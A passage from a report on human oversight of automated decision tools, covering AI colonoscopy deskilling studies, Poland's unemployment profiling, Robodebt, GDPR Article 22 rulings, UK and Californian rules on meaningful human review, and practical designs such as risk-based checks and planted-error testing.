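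Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the decline, which could plausibly have been as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

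Other changes at the clinics might explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also questioned whether people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

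The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be chance. If the software helps, as many randomised trials have found, something else may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them may also have become worse at working without AI.

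Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, proposed that doctors might have paid less attention to spotting polyps and more to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they saw the whole bowel lining. According to the letter, this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

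A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after. Among inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over about 17 months could have hidden a loss of skill.

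Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Regaining skills after AI use stops would not help a benefits office much, because its caseworkers need their own judgment while they are using the tool.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate assessments of how well people perform with and without it. The county could add two old claims with known outcomes to the caseworker's daily files, hide their scores, and tell her afterwards how she did. This would use two of the 17 full checks she has time for each day.

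## Authority and incentives inside the deploying organisation

Suppose the county's caseworker has 25 minutes for the cleaner's file and knows that most flags on people with two employers are wrong. She compares the two sets of payslips and concludes that the payment should continue. She may still let the payment stop, because releasing the money requires a supervisor who is away until Monday, or because a colleague got a reprimand last month for dismissing a flag that turned out to be right.

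### Permission, means and personal cost

An overseer has formal authority if the rules allow her to change an outcome. According to the EDPS, the advisory group that Ofqual set up for its grading algorithm lacked this authority, because it had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. The caseworker does have formal authority, since county policy lets her dismiss any flag. She has practical authority only if her dismissal takes effect, which requires enough time before the payment run, a button that releases the money, and a manager who will not reinstate the flag. Even then, dismissing a flag may mean ten minutes of typing, a missed target or blame for a mistake for her.

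A legislature can grant formal authority in one sentence. Practical authority costs the office money, and the personal cost depends largely on how managers respond when an overseer gets something wrong. On self-interest alone, the caseworker would dismiss a flag only if

q × M > w + (1 − q) × B

where q is the chance that the flag is wrong, M is what it costs her to let a wrong flag stand, w is the cost of the time a dismissal takes, and B is the trouble she expects for dismissing a correct flag.

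Suppose M is still $60 and she spends ten minutes, or $6 of her time, writing down her reasons for dismissing a flag. B could easily be $240, because her manager will probably hear about a fraudster she let through but not about a claimant who went without money and never complained. She would then dismiss a flag only if she thought it at least 82 percent likely to be wrong. Of the flags on people with one employer, 71 percent are wrong, so she would let all of them stand unless she looked more closely. If she instead weighed the claimant's $600 loss from a wrongly stopped payment against a $200 overpayment, she would dismiss any flag she thought at least 26 percent likely to be wrong.

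If the office stopped asking for a written reason, her threshold for overriding would fall only to 80 percent. If it kept the form but treated both kinds of mistake alike, at $60 each, the threshold would fall to 55 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an office that simplifies its forms but still punishes only one kind of mistake may see few additional overrides.

### Three profiles in Poland

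From 2014 to 2019, Poland's local labour offices had to assign each unemployed person to one of three groups, called profiles of assistance. There was not enough help for everyone. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any form of employment programme.

People in profile I, whom the tool rated most employable, mainly got help finding vacancies, with other services where justified. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III, rated least employable, could not use the regular programmes, and the special programmes intended for them hardly existed. Between 2015 and 2019, roughly a third of unemployed people were in profile III and only about 2 percent in profile I.

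The tool was a simple points system with 24 questions and no machine learning. The software filled in eight answers, such as the person's age, sex and education, from existing records, and a counsellor ticked the other 16 during an interview. Answers earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person was less employable. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, multiplied them by coefficients, and compared the result with fixed boundaries. Some of the points were odd. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, note that a person got seven points for knowing no foreign language but only two for having been out of work for one to two years.

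Formally, the profiling software was only advisory. A Polish regulation of May 2014, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, made the labour office responsible for setting the profile, and a counsellor could change the result by typing a justification into the system. But unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and anyone who refused to take part lost their unemployed status. In December 2016, the Ombudsman complained to the constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) that the law gave people no adequate way to contest a profile.

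### How often counsellors changed the result

In the tool's first months, counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, or about one in 170. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* takes this figure from a letter that the labour ministry sent to the directors of labour offices. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues trace it to the ministry's report on why counsellors changed profiles in 2014. About half of the counsellors had never changed a profile, and in 32 percent of offices nobody had.

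Changes probably became more common later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate below 4 percent, citing research published in 2022. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen counsellor at each of 190 offices what they did about results that seemed wrong. Fifty-eight percent said they always or usually corrected them, while 33 percent said they usually or always left them unchanged. People tend to describe their own work favourably, so the true share who let doubtful results stand may be higher.

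The override rate also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. They supplied two thirds of the answers and could steer the score without recording an override. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. According to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*, some counsellors adjusted the profile to fit what the unemployed person expected.

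The ministry wrongly took the low rate of corrections as evidence that the tool's results were sound, without testing whether the tool measured what it was supposed to measure. Yet the ministry acknowledged in its own reports that counsellors avoided making corrections.

### Why counsellors left results alone

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the profiling tool but still reluctant to overrule it, so automation bias is at best a partial explanation of this. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 labour offices, described by Flaszyńska (2020) in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, 44.6 percent of offices said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives a similar figure as a share of staff, but the survey counted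 offices.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the factors that shape frontline oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence roughly fits these groups, although some causes belong in more than one.

The policy contradicted itself in a way that neither more time nor more expertise would have resolved. The ministry introduced the tool partly to reduce subjective decisions by counsellors, and later credited it with making their decisions more uniform. But the ministry relied on the same counsellors to notice wrong results, and each correction brought back the personal judgment it wanted to limit. Its handbook allowed counsellors to change a result when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers, which encouraged them to look for dishonest people more than for faults in the tool.

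Lack of time was mainly an organisational problem. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and the reform added profiling to their work without improving staffing. One understaffed office spent about seven minutes on each interview, the same time the county's caseworker has for a file. By December 2014 the national average was 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where people may have been unwilling to mention an illness or a criminal record.

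Other organisational causes would have remained even in a well-staffed office. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe managers as intermediaries between the policy and the staff, so a counsellor's practical authority could depend on her manager. If the manager discouraged changes, a counsellor who made one risked trouble with the manager as well as the ministry.

Offices that got more people into work also received money for staff bonuses. Flaszyńska says poorly paid employees often saw these bonuses as an extra month's salary. One senior manager told researchers about urging staff to offer training to motivated people in profile I, because this would improve the office's results. Counsellors therefore had a reason to use their discretion for people who were likely to find work anyway, and little reason to move anyone out of profile III.

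The clearest problem with professionalism was that counsellors had no uniform instructions for conducting the interview or for handling answers that were not on the list. In the 2019 survey, 61 percent said they encountered such answers in at least half of their interviews, and 82 percent reworded questions at least that often. Two people in the same situation could therefore get different scores depending on their counsellor. Training might have reduced this variation.

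Training would probably have done less to change what counsellors thought of the unemployed. Some believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. They had some grounds for suspicion, since 41 percent of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave insurance as their main reason. But the belief made it easier to accept a profile that excluded people from help. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of those in profile III.

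The software added to counsellors' lack of knowledge and to the personal risk of changing a result. It hid the formula, so a counsellor could see that a result looked wrong but could not tell which answer had caused it. If she changed the result, a message highlighted in green reminded her that the system registered all changes. Access to the formula would have helped with the first problem, but greater expertise would not have removed the message.

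### One click to accept, an explanation to refuse

Britain's Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases that recommends how officials should deal with people facing immigration enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without explaining why, but if they disagree they must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. The Home Office said that officials considered every recommendation on its merits.

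We can learn from the manuals how the screen works, but not how often officials accept recommendations they doubt. The evidence from Poland is somewhat better. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors seldom changed a profile, partly because they had to write a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The ministry later added a list of standard reasons to encourage corrections. The rate of corrections seems to have risen afterwards, but the list may not be the cause. Counsellors had also become more experienced, and the initial rush to profile everyone already registered was over.

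When agreeing and disagreeing take about the same effort, people can disagree quite freely. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who chose between two candidates often went against the AI. But extra effort does not always prevent overrides. Allegheny County's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases, yet they dismissed about a third of them. Getting approval took longer, but it may have made an override less risky for the screener because the supervisor shared responsibility for it.

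Requiring overseers to explain their decisions in writing might help an auditor investigate a pattern like the racial gap in Kentucky judges' overrides. But an official can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, and if only overrides require an explanation, the auditor will have no written reasons to examine for the acceptances.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Unlike the Polish counsellors, staff under Australia's Robodebt scheme often did not see a result before it took effect. The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records, and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023.

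Before the scheme began in 2015, the agency matched these records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only about 20,000 of them, or 7 percent, chosen by risk. An officer would examine the person's record and ask her, or if necessary her employer, for payslips, because what she was owed depended on her earnings in each fortnight. The agency did not have enough staff to investigate the rest, but it did not turn them into debts.

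Under Robodebt, the agency largely stopped collecting this evidence itself. It asked people to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and if they did not or could not, it averaged their annual income over 26 fortnights. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging turns her $13,000 into $500 for every fortnight, so she seems to have concealed $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. Anyone who saw her payslips would know that she had reported her income correctly.

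In the online version, introduced in 2016, the system could calculate a debt and send the demand before any employee had examined the case. The main problem was therefore not that officials deferred to a computer, since often no official was overseeing the decision. The earlier process was also flawed, because officers sometimes used averages when they could not get payslips, but they did so on a much smaller scale and usually after looking for better evidence.

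Employees still answered calls and dealt with disputed cases, and some told the commission about pressure to meet targets for completed reviews. Such a target penalises an officer who waits for a payslip, because she could close the case sooner by accepting the average. The government had also counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, and each debt an officer cancelled made these harder to achieve. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the errors she saw. She had the expertise and was willing to speak up, but had no authority to stop the averaging, which continued until late 2019.

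### Better oversight or a different system

More time would have helped some people in Poland. With half an hour, a counsellor could have learned that someone was homeless and asked what help he needed. But she could not have checked his score, because nobody had established what a correct score would be. The ministry had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it had adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions vary together. Alpha for "readiness" rose from 0.395 to above 0.7, but answers can vary together without showing who would benefit from a training course.

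The ministry also decided in advance what share of people should be in each profile. It first aimed for 20 percent in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III, then changed the targets to 15, 70 and 15, and set the boundaries to match. An overseer can correct an error only if there is a right answer to compare it with, and boundaries set to meet quotas did not provide one. Nobody could therefore have calculated whether these counsellors corrected more errors than they introduced, however much time the counsellors had.

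A counsellor could have ignored the score and chosen help that suited the person's needs, as the statute required. If every counsellor had done this, the tool would have served no purpose, and the programmes would still have had too few places. Poland's constitutional court ruled against profiling in June 2018 on the procedural ground that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified the data it used. Parliament abolished profiling the following year. Offices could then offer any form of help to anyone, and Flaszyńska reports that they kept the questionnaire as an optional aid, with room for written answers. Abolishing profiling did not give counsellors more time. The OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services* describes a decline in the number of specialised staff, particularly those who work directly with clients.

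Each Robodebt case had a right answer, and staff knew how to find it. But the agency planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, some 39 times as many as it had previously carried out in a year. Checking them all in the old way would have required a similar increase in staff, who would then have cancelled many of the debts, so the expected savings depended on not checking. Income averaging was also unlawful as the sole basis for a debt, as government lawyers had warned in 2014, so even careful review by an official could not have made such a debt valid.

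An organisation can tell whether the problem is too little oversight or an unsuitable tool by imagining an overseer who has a whole day for a single case and no reason to fear her manager. If the tool's output would still help her, or at least direct her to a case worth examining, more time and authority may be enough. If she would do better to ignore it, the organisation should reconsider using the tool at all. The county's tool would pass this test. Most of its flags are mistaken, but it flags most of the claims that are actually wrong, and a caseworker who has time to read the payslips can usually tell which flags are right.

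## When a human review counts in law

If the office stops the cleaner's payment, the caseworker's name will be on the decision. A court could treat the decision as hers or the software's, depending on the country and on what she did before she signed. Many laws protect people more strongly when software decides alone, so an office can avoid some duties by having a person decide. This gives the office a reason to have staff sign decisions even if they have no time to read the files.

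### What 41 policies ask of a reviewer

Of the 41 policies that Green collected, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, and all 20 are proposed or enacted laws. Read literally, they require only that a person take some part, so a caseworker who confirms 60 flags without opening a file would satisfy them. Most of these laws also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that many people will not know about this right, and that those who do can use it only after the decision has harmed them.

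Another 14 policies stress human discretion, ten of them for risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Allegheny County, for example, says that its supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. Under such a policy, reviewers must be free to disagree with the tool. A token review can meet this requirement too, because reviewers have discretion even if they never use it, as with the Polish counsellors who never changed a profile.

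The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. Together, they suggest that a reviewer needs the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and a willingness to weigh all the relevant information. A token review clearly fails this standard in principle, but Green found no definition precise enough to show whether a particular review passes. Five of the seven were guidance, so the strictest wording mostly had less legal force than the weakest.

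Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that exempting systems that involve a human encourages organisations to claim human involvement without saying what the person does. They go too far in saying that people affected by such systems have no protection under EU data protection law, since other parts of that law, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate, still apply. But the incentive is real, and courts and regulators have spent several years trying to weaken it.

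### Article 22 in court

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit payment would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

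According to Baum and Laux, people commonly read Article 22 as requiring a human step without which there would be no decision. Even a routine signature is such a step if it is compulsory. But 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

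In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid with its ruling in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was low. The judges saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

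If a European benefits office accepted almost every flag, a claimant could use this judgment to argue that the score had already decided her case. Some of the legal duties might then fall on the producer of the score, which could be an outside company. The court did not quantify how heavily someone must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that applies a fixed cutoff is a clearer case than a caseworker who sometimes reads the payslips.

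Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a dispute over drivers' accounts that Uber had deactivated after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said employees in a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review must therefore be able to show what its reviewers did.

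The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software alone had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the deactivation decisions first.

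### The British and Californian definitions

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now replaced it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A parallel rule for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same wording. The standard that Green found mostly in guidance is now in statute, though without an exact definition of meaningful involvement.

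Parliament also changed what happens when a review fails the test. The regulator says the rules have moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) reports that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required safeguards that let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many benefits offices hold.

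The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, explained how it interprets "meaningful" in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, and take the relevant data into account. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision, and organisations to record what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions unreviewed.

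The caseworker has time to check 17 of her 60 files fully. On the ICO's view, only those 17 decisions involve a human. If she spent seven minutes on each file instead, all 60 might count. Because the law applies to each decision separately, it can favour short checks that catch fewer errors.

A British office could also accept that software decides the 43 and provide the safeguards. If one in twenty of those claimants objected, the caseworker would have about two more files a day to review in full, which is manageable. But people who did not know they could object, or were too ill or busy to do so, would get no review.

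The ICO found that many employers had misjudged whether their hiring decisions were solely automated. Most of those it studied believed that their hiring managers made the decisions and that the software only helped. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees candidates rated red, amber or green, and who looks carefully at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. If a benefits office examined flags only when it was inclined to release the money, its decisions to stop payments would have the same problem.

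The guidance is still a draft. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). For now, the ICO's criteria are good evidence of how the regulator will read Article 22A, but a court could read it differently.

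California has put a more detailed definition into binding rules. Under section 7001 of the regulations implementing the California Consumer Privacy Act, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision. The reviewer must analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business uses the output without such a reviewer, it must tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

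The Californian rules apply to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not cover public bodies such as county benefits offices. They require reviewers to have less technical knowledge than the British draft does. A Californian reviewer has to know what a score of 90 means for her decision, but not necessarily how the software arrived at it.

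### The older duty to make inquiries

A British official can be meaningfully involved in a decision and still make it unlawfully. Public authorities must inform themselves before they decide, a duty lawyers trace to a 1976 judgment, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. In that case, a newly elected council had decided to abandon an approved plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils. It had little time to organise the selection, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan.

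As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister, who lost the case, knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI advice. If the advice materially influences the decision, the authority should look into the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. An official who stops a payment because of a flag, when nobody has asked how often such flags are right, is in much the same position as the minister, knowing one worrying fact but not what it implies.

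Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good those inputs are. For an overloaded office, investigating the tool takes less work than fully checking every file. The results of a test on 100 flags would be relevant to every later decision until the tool or the population of claimants changed. Nobody knows yet whether a court would consider such a test sufficient.

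The duty is hard to enforce against an authority. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for authorities to decide what to find out. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to know whether the system works.

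Huq's argument seems strongest when an official treats the score as evidence of fraud, and weaker when the official treats it only as a reason to read the payslips. The argument may also take a long time to reach a court. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that very few automated decisions in the UK have been challenged in court over the past ten years, even though automation is common in government.

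### Three reviewers

Suppose a caseworker has full authority to dismiss flags but only 30 seconds for each file. Her review satisfies a literal reading of "solely" and any policy that requires only discretion. But if a file is 40 pages long, she has less than a second per page and cannot consider the relevant information, so her review fails the European guidance, the British draft and the Californian definition. A British authority might also breach the Tameside duty if it relied on a score that she had no time to question.

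None of these rules sets a minimum review time, and 30 seconds may be enough to see that a flag about a duplicate bank account is mistaken. Except in extreme cases like Cigna's, an investigator would need to know which documents the caseworker opened, as well as how long the review took, to decide whether it counts.

Her colleague has an hour for each file and the same authority, but nobody has told her how the tool works. She finds nothing wrong with the cleaner's payslips but stops the payment anyway, assuming the tool used information she doesn't have. She fails the British draft's requirement to understand the system's logic and limitations. She also fails the Californian definition, because she does not know how to interpret the output. The European guidance is less clear, since "competence" could mean knowing the benefit rules, which she does. If nobody else in a British office had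 looked into the tool's reliability either, Huq's argument would apply directly.

Training records and the developer's instructions would help to show what this caseworker knew. Asking her what a score of 90 means, or checking her notes for reasons that refer to data the tool never had, would reveal more. But her ignorance matters much less if she ignores the score and decides from the payslips. The ICO's criteria, applied strictly, could classify even that decision as solely automated, which would be odd given that a person spent an hour on it. A court would probably care more about whether she had made up her own mind.

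A caseworker who has enough time, authority and knowledge of the system may meet all of these rules even if she agrees with the tool 99 percent of the time. None of the rules requires a minimum number of overrides, and if 99 percent of the tool's outputs are right, a perfect reviewer would agree exactly that often. In 2019 the ICO said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Routine agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the review was token.

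In the county office, the same agreement rate would be alarming, because a caseworker who upheld 99 percent of the tool's flags would let at least 454 of the 460 wrong ones stand. Testing her with planted errors would help show why she upheld wrong flags. Her review was a token one if she upheld them without opening the payslips. If she read the payslips but misjudged them, she was meaningfully involved and still failed to protect the claimants.

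The SCHUFA judgment might also apply to her, but only if she agrees because of the score. If she reaches the same answer from the payslips alone, she is not drawing strongly on the score. To find out whether she is, the office would have to hide the score and see what she decides.

A reviewer can pass these legal tests without correcting more errors than she introduces. The tests mainly concern whether a person really took part in the decision, while the EU's AI Act separately requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The office also holds almost all the evidence of what the reviewer did. The cleaner has a letter with a caseworker's name on it, and she would get the same letter from any of the three.

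## Oversight that works with limited staff

The county's caseworker can fully check 17 of the 60 files she receives each day. If she picks them at random, she catches on average about 0.7 of the three errors in the 60 files. Even if the office can't hire anyone, it can change which files she checks, how many she receives and what she sees when she opens one.

### Checking where errors are likely

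Errors are rarely spread evenly across files. Suppose the office sorts the day's files so that the 17 most likely to be wrong come first, and those 17 (28 percent of the files) contain 60 percent of the errors. The caseworker then catches about 1.4 errors a day (3 × 0.6 × 0.8), twice as many as before, in the same hours. The gain depends entirely on the sorting, because if the first 17 files contained only 28 percent of the errors, she would catch no more errors than if she picked files at random.

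One way to choose which cases a person checks is by the tool's own confidence. The EDPS recommends more checks where confidence is low or the risk is high, and thinks a welfare system should hand a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. But it warns that systems are often bad at detecting the limits of their own abilities. A system may also register high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built a way for it to hand the case over.

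Sorting by confidence fails when the tool assigns high confidence to wrong answers. If it flags uneven wages as fraud with high confidence, the cleaner's file goes to the bottom of the pile. Under random selection there was a 28 percent chance that someone would read her payslips, and now there is none. The same is true for everyone else with two jobs, so the remaining errors fall on the same people every month. The office doesn't discover these errors because it doesn't check those files.

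The office can limit this problem by keeping some random checks. If the caseworker spends 14 of her 17 checks on the top of the pile and three on files picked at random from the rest, she still catches about 1.3 errors a day. Over a year she also checks 660 files that she would have missed because of the sorting, which is probably enough for her to notice that wage flags are often wrong. The office can then move those flags to the top, whatever the tool's confidence.

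Sorting takes almost none of the caseworker's time. Any office can record the kind of claim and what each full check found. Turning confidence scores into a reliable ranking takes statistical skill that an office of six probably lacks. The developer may have that skill, but it needs the office's records to know which flags were wrong.

### Taking only as many flags as staff can check

The office could also raise the flagging threshold until each caseworker receives 17 flags a day. It would then need a rule for any flags beyond that number, because without one they would become a backlog or the software would decide them by default.

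Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) propose such a rule for public benefits in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. They suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour whenever they cannot review the system's output in time. They also recommend that agencies increase staffing as the caseload grows and subtract the cost of oversight from the savings they expect from a tool.

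The presumption in favor of paying saves money only if enough flags are wrong. Suppose nobody can check 100 flags, and each wrongly stopped payment loses $600 while each overpayment loses $200. If only 26 percent of the flags are right, paying everyone costs $5,200 and stopping every payment costs $44,400. If 95 percent are right, paying everyone costs $19,000 and stopping every payment costs $3,000. At these losses, the presumption is cheaper whenever more than a quarter of the flags are wrong, and the office can estimate that share from its random checks.

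The totals don't show who bears the loss. A wrongly stopped payment hurts someone who may have no savings, while an overpayment mostly hurts the public budget, unless the office later demands the money back. If the presumption left the cleaner with a debt two years later, it would protect them much less than it seems to. The rule also doesn't suit every service. If a child-protection agency presumed that unreviewed reports were harmless, it could leave a child in danger, so it would need to rank the reports it lacked the staff to review by urgency or pass them to another team.

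Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban did not test their proposal, but there is some indirect support for changing the default: the patent examiners granted more patents when they had less time.

A limit on flags takes no staff time and hardly any technical knowledge, but it requires a manager willing to tell her superiors that the office will investigate fewer claims than the tool could flag. She can usually change the threshold herself, but the rule about unchecked flags may need approval from the legislature or whoever funds the benefit.

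### Judging before the score appears

A caseworker who sees a score of 90 before she opens the payslips may read them as evidence of fraud. If she writes down her own conclusion first, she can compare the score with it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice from an algorithm swayed people, but had less effect on those who saw it after making their own judgment.

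The physicians who used CORA also judged first and still accepted some of its wrong advice, so the protection is incomplete. If judging first also makes people reject some good advice, it is better suited to a tool that is often wrong than to one that rarely is.

Judging first also takes a lot of time, because the caseworker has to do the whole check without help. The EDPS suggests it only for tasks that are not time-sensitive. In the county office, it could work for the 17 files she checks fully, but not for the files she spends seven minutes on.

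Even with the score hidden, she would know that the tool had flagged every file on her desk. The office could mix in unflagged claims so that she could not tell which were flagged. If five of her 17 daily files were unflagged, she would check 29 percent fewer flagged ones. In return, she might catch wrong claims that the tool had missed, but these are so rare in the county (40 in 9,380) that she would find about one every three months.

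Less demanding designs change only the screen. It could show the pay records first and the score last. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to see the raw data a claimant submitted alongside the system's interpretation, so that they don't give the interpretation too much weight. The screen could also ask questions about the advice, which helped people in the *Engaging with AI* experiment. The developer would have to build these features, but even without them a caseworker can write down her view before she scrolls to the score.

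### Measuring whether overseers find errors

An office can test its reviews by planting errors and counting how many its staff find. Security screeners who check X-ray images already work this way. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they spotted them. The insertions keep screeners alert during long stretches without a real threat and measure their performance.

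The EDPS also mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers examined the cases, but planting 50 wrong recommendations and seeing how many they caught would help to show this.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with checklists. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has warned the overseers about trusting AI too much, whether they have had training, and whether the system has a stop button. The county could answer yes to all three even if its caseworkers upheld every planted error. An empirical test would check whether overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when they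 should, and override correctly.

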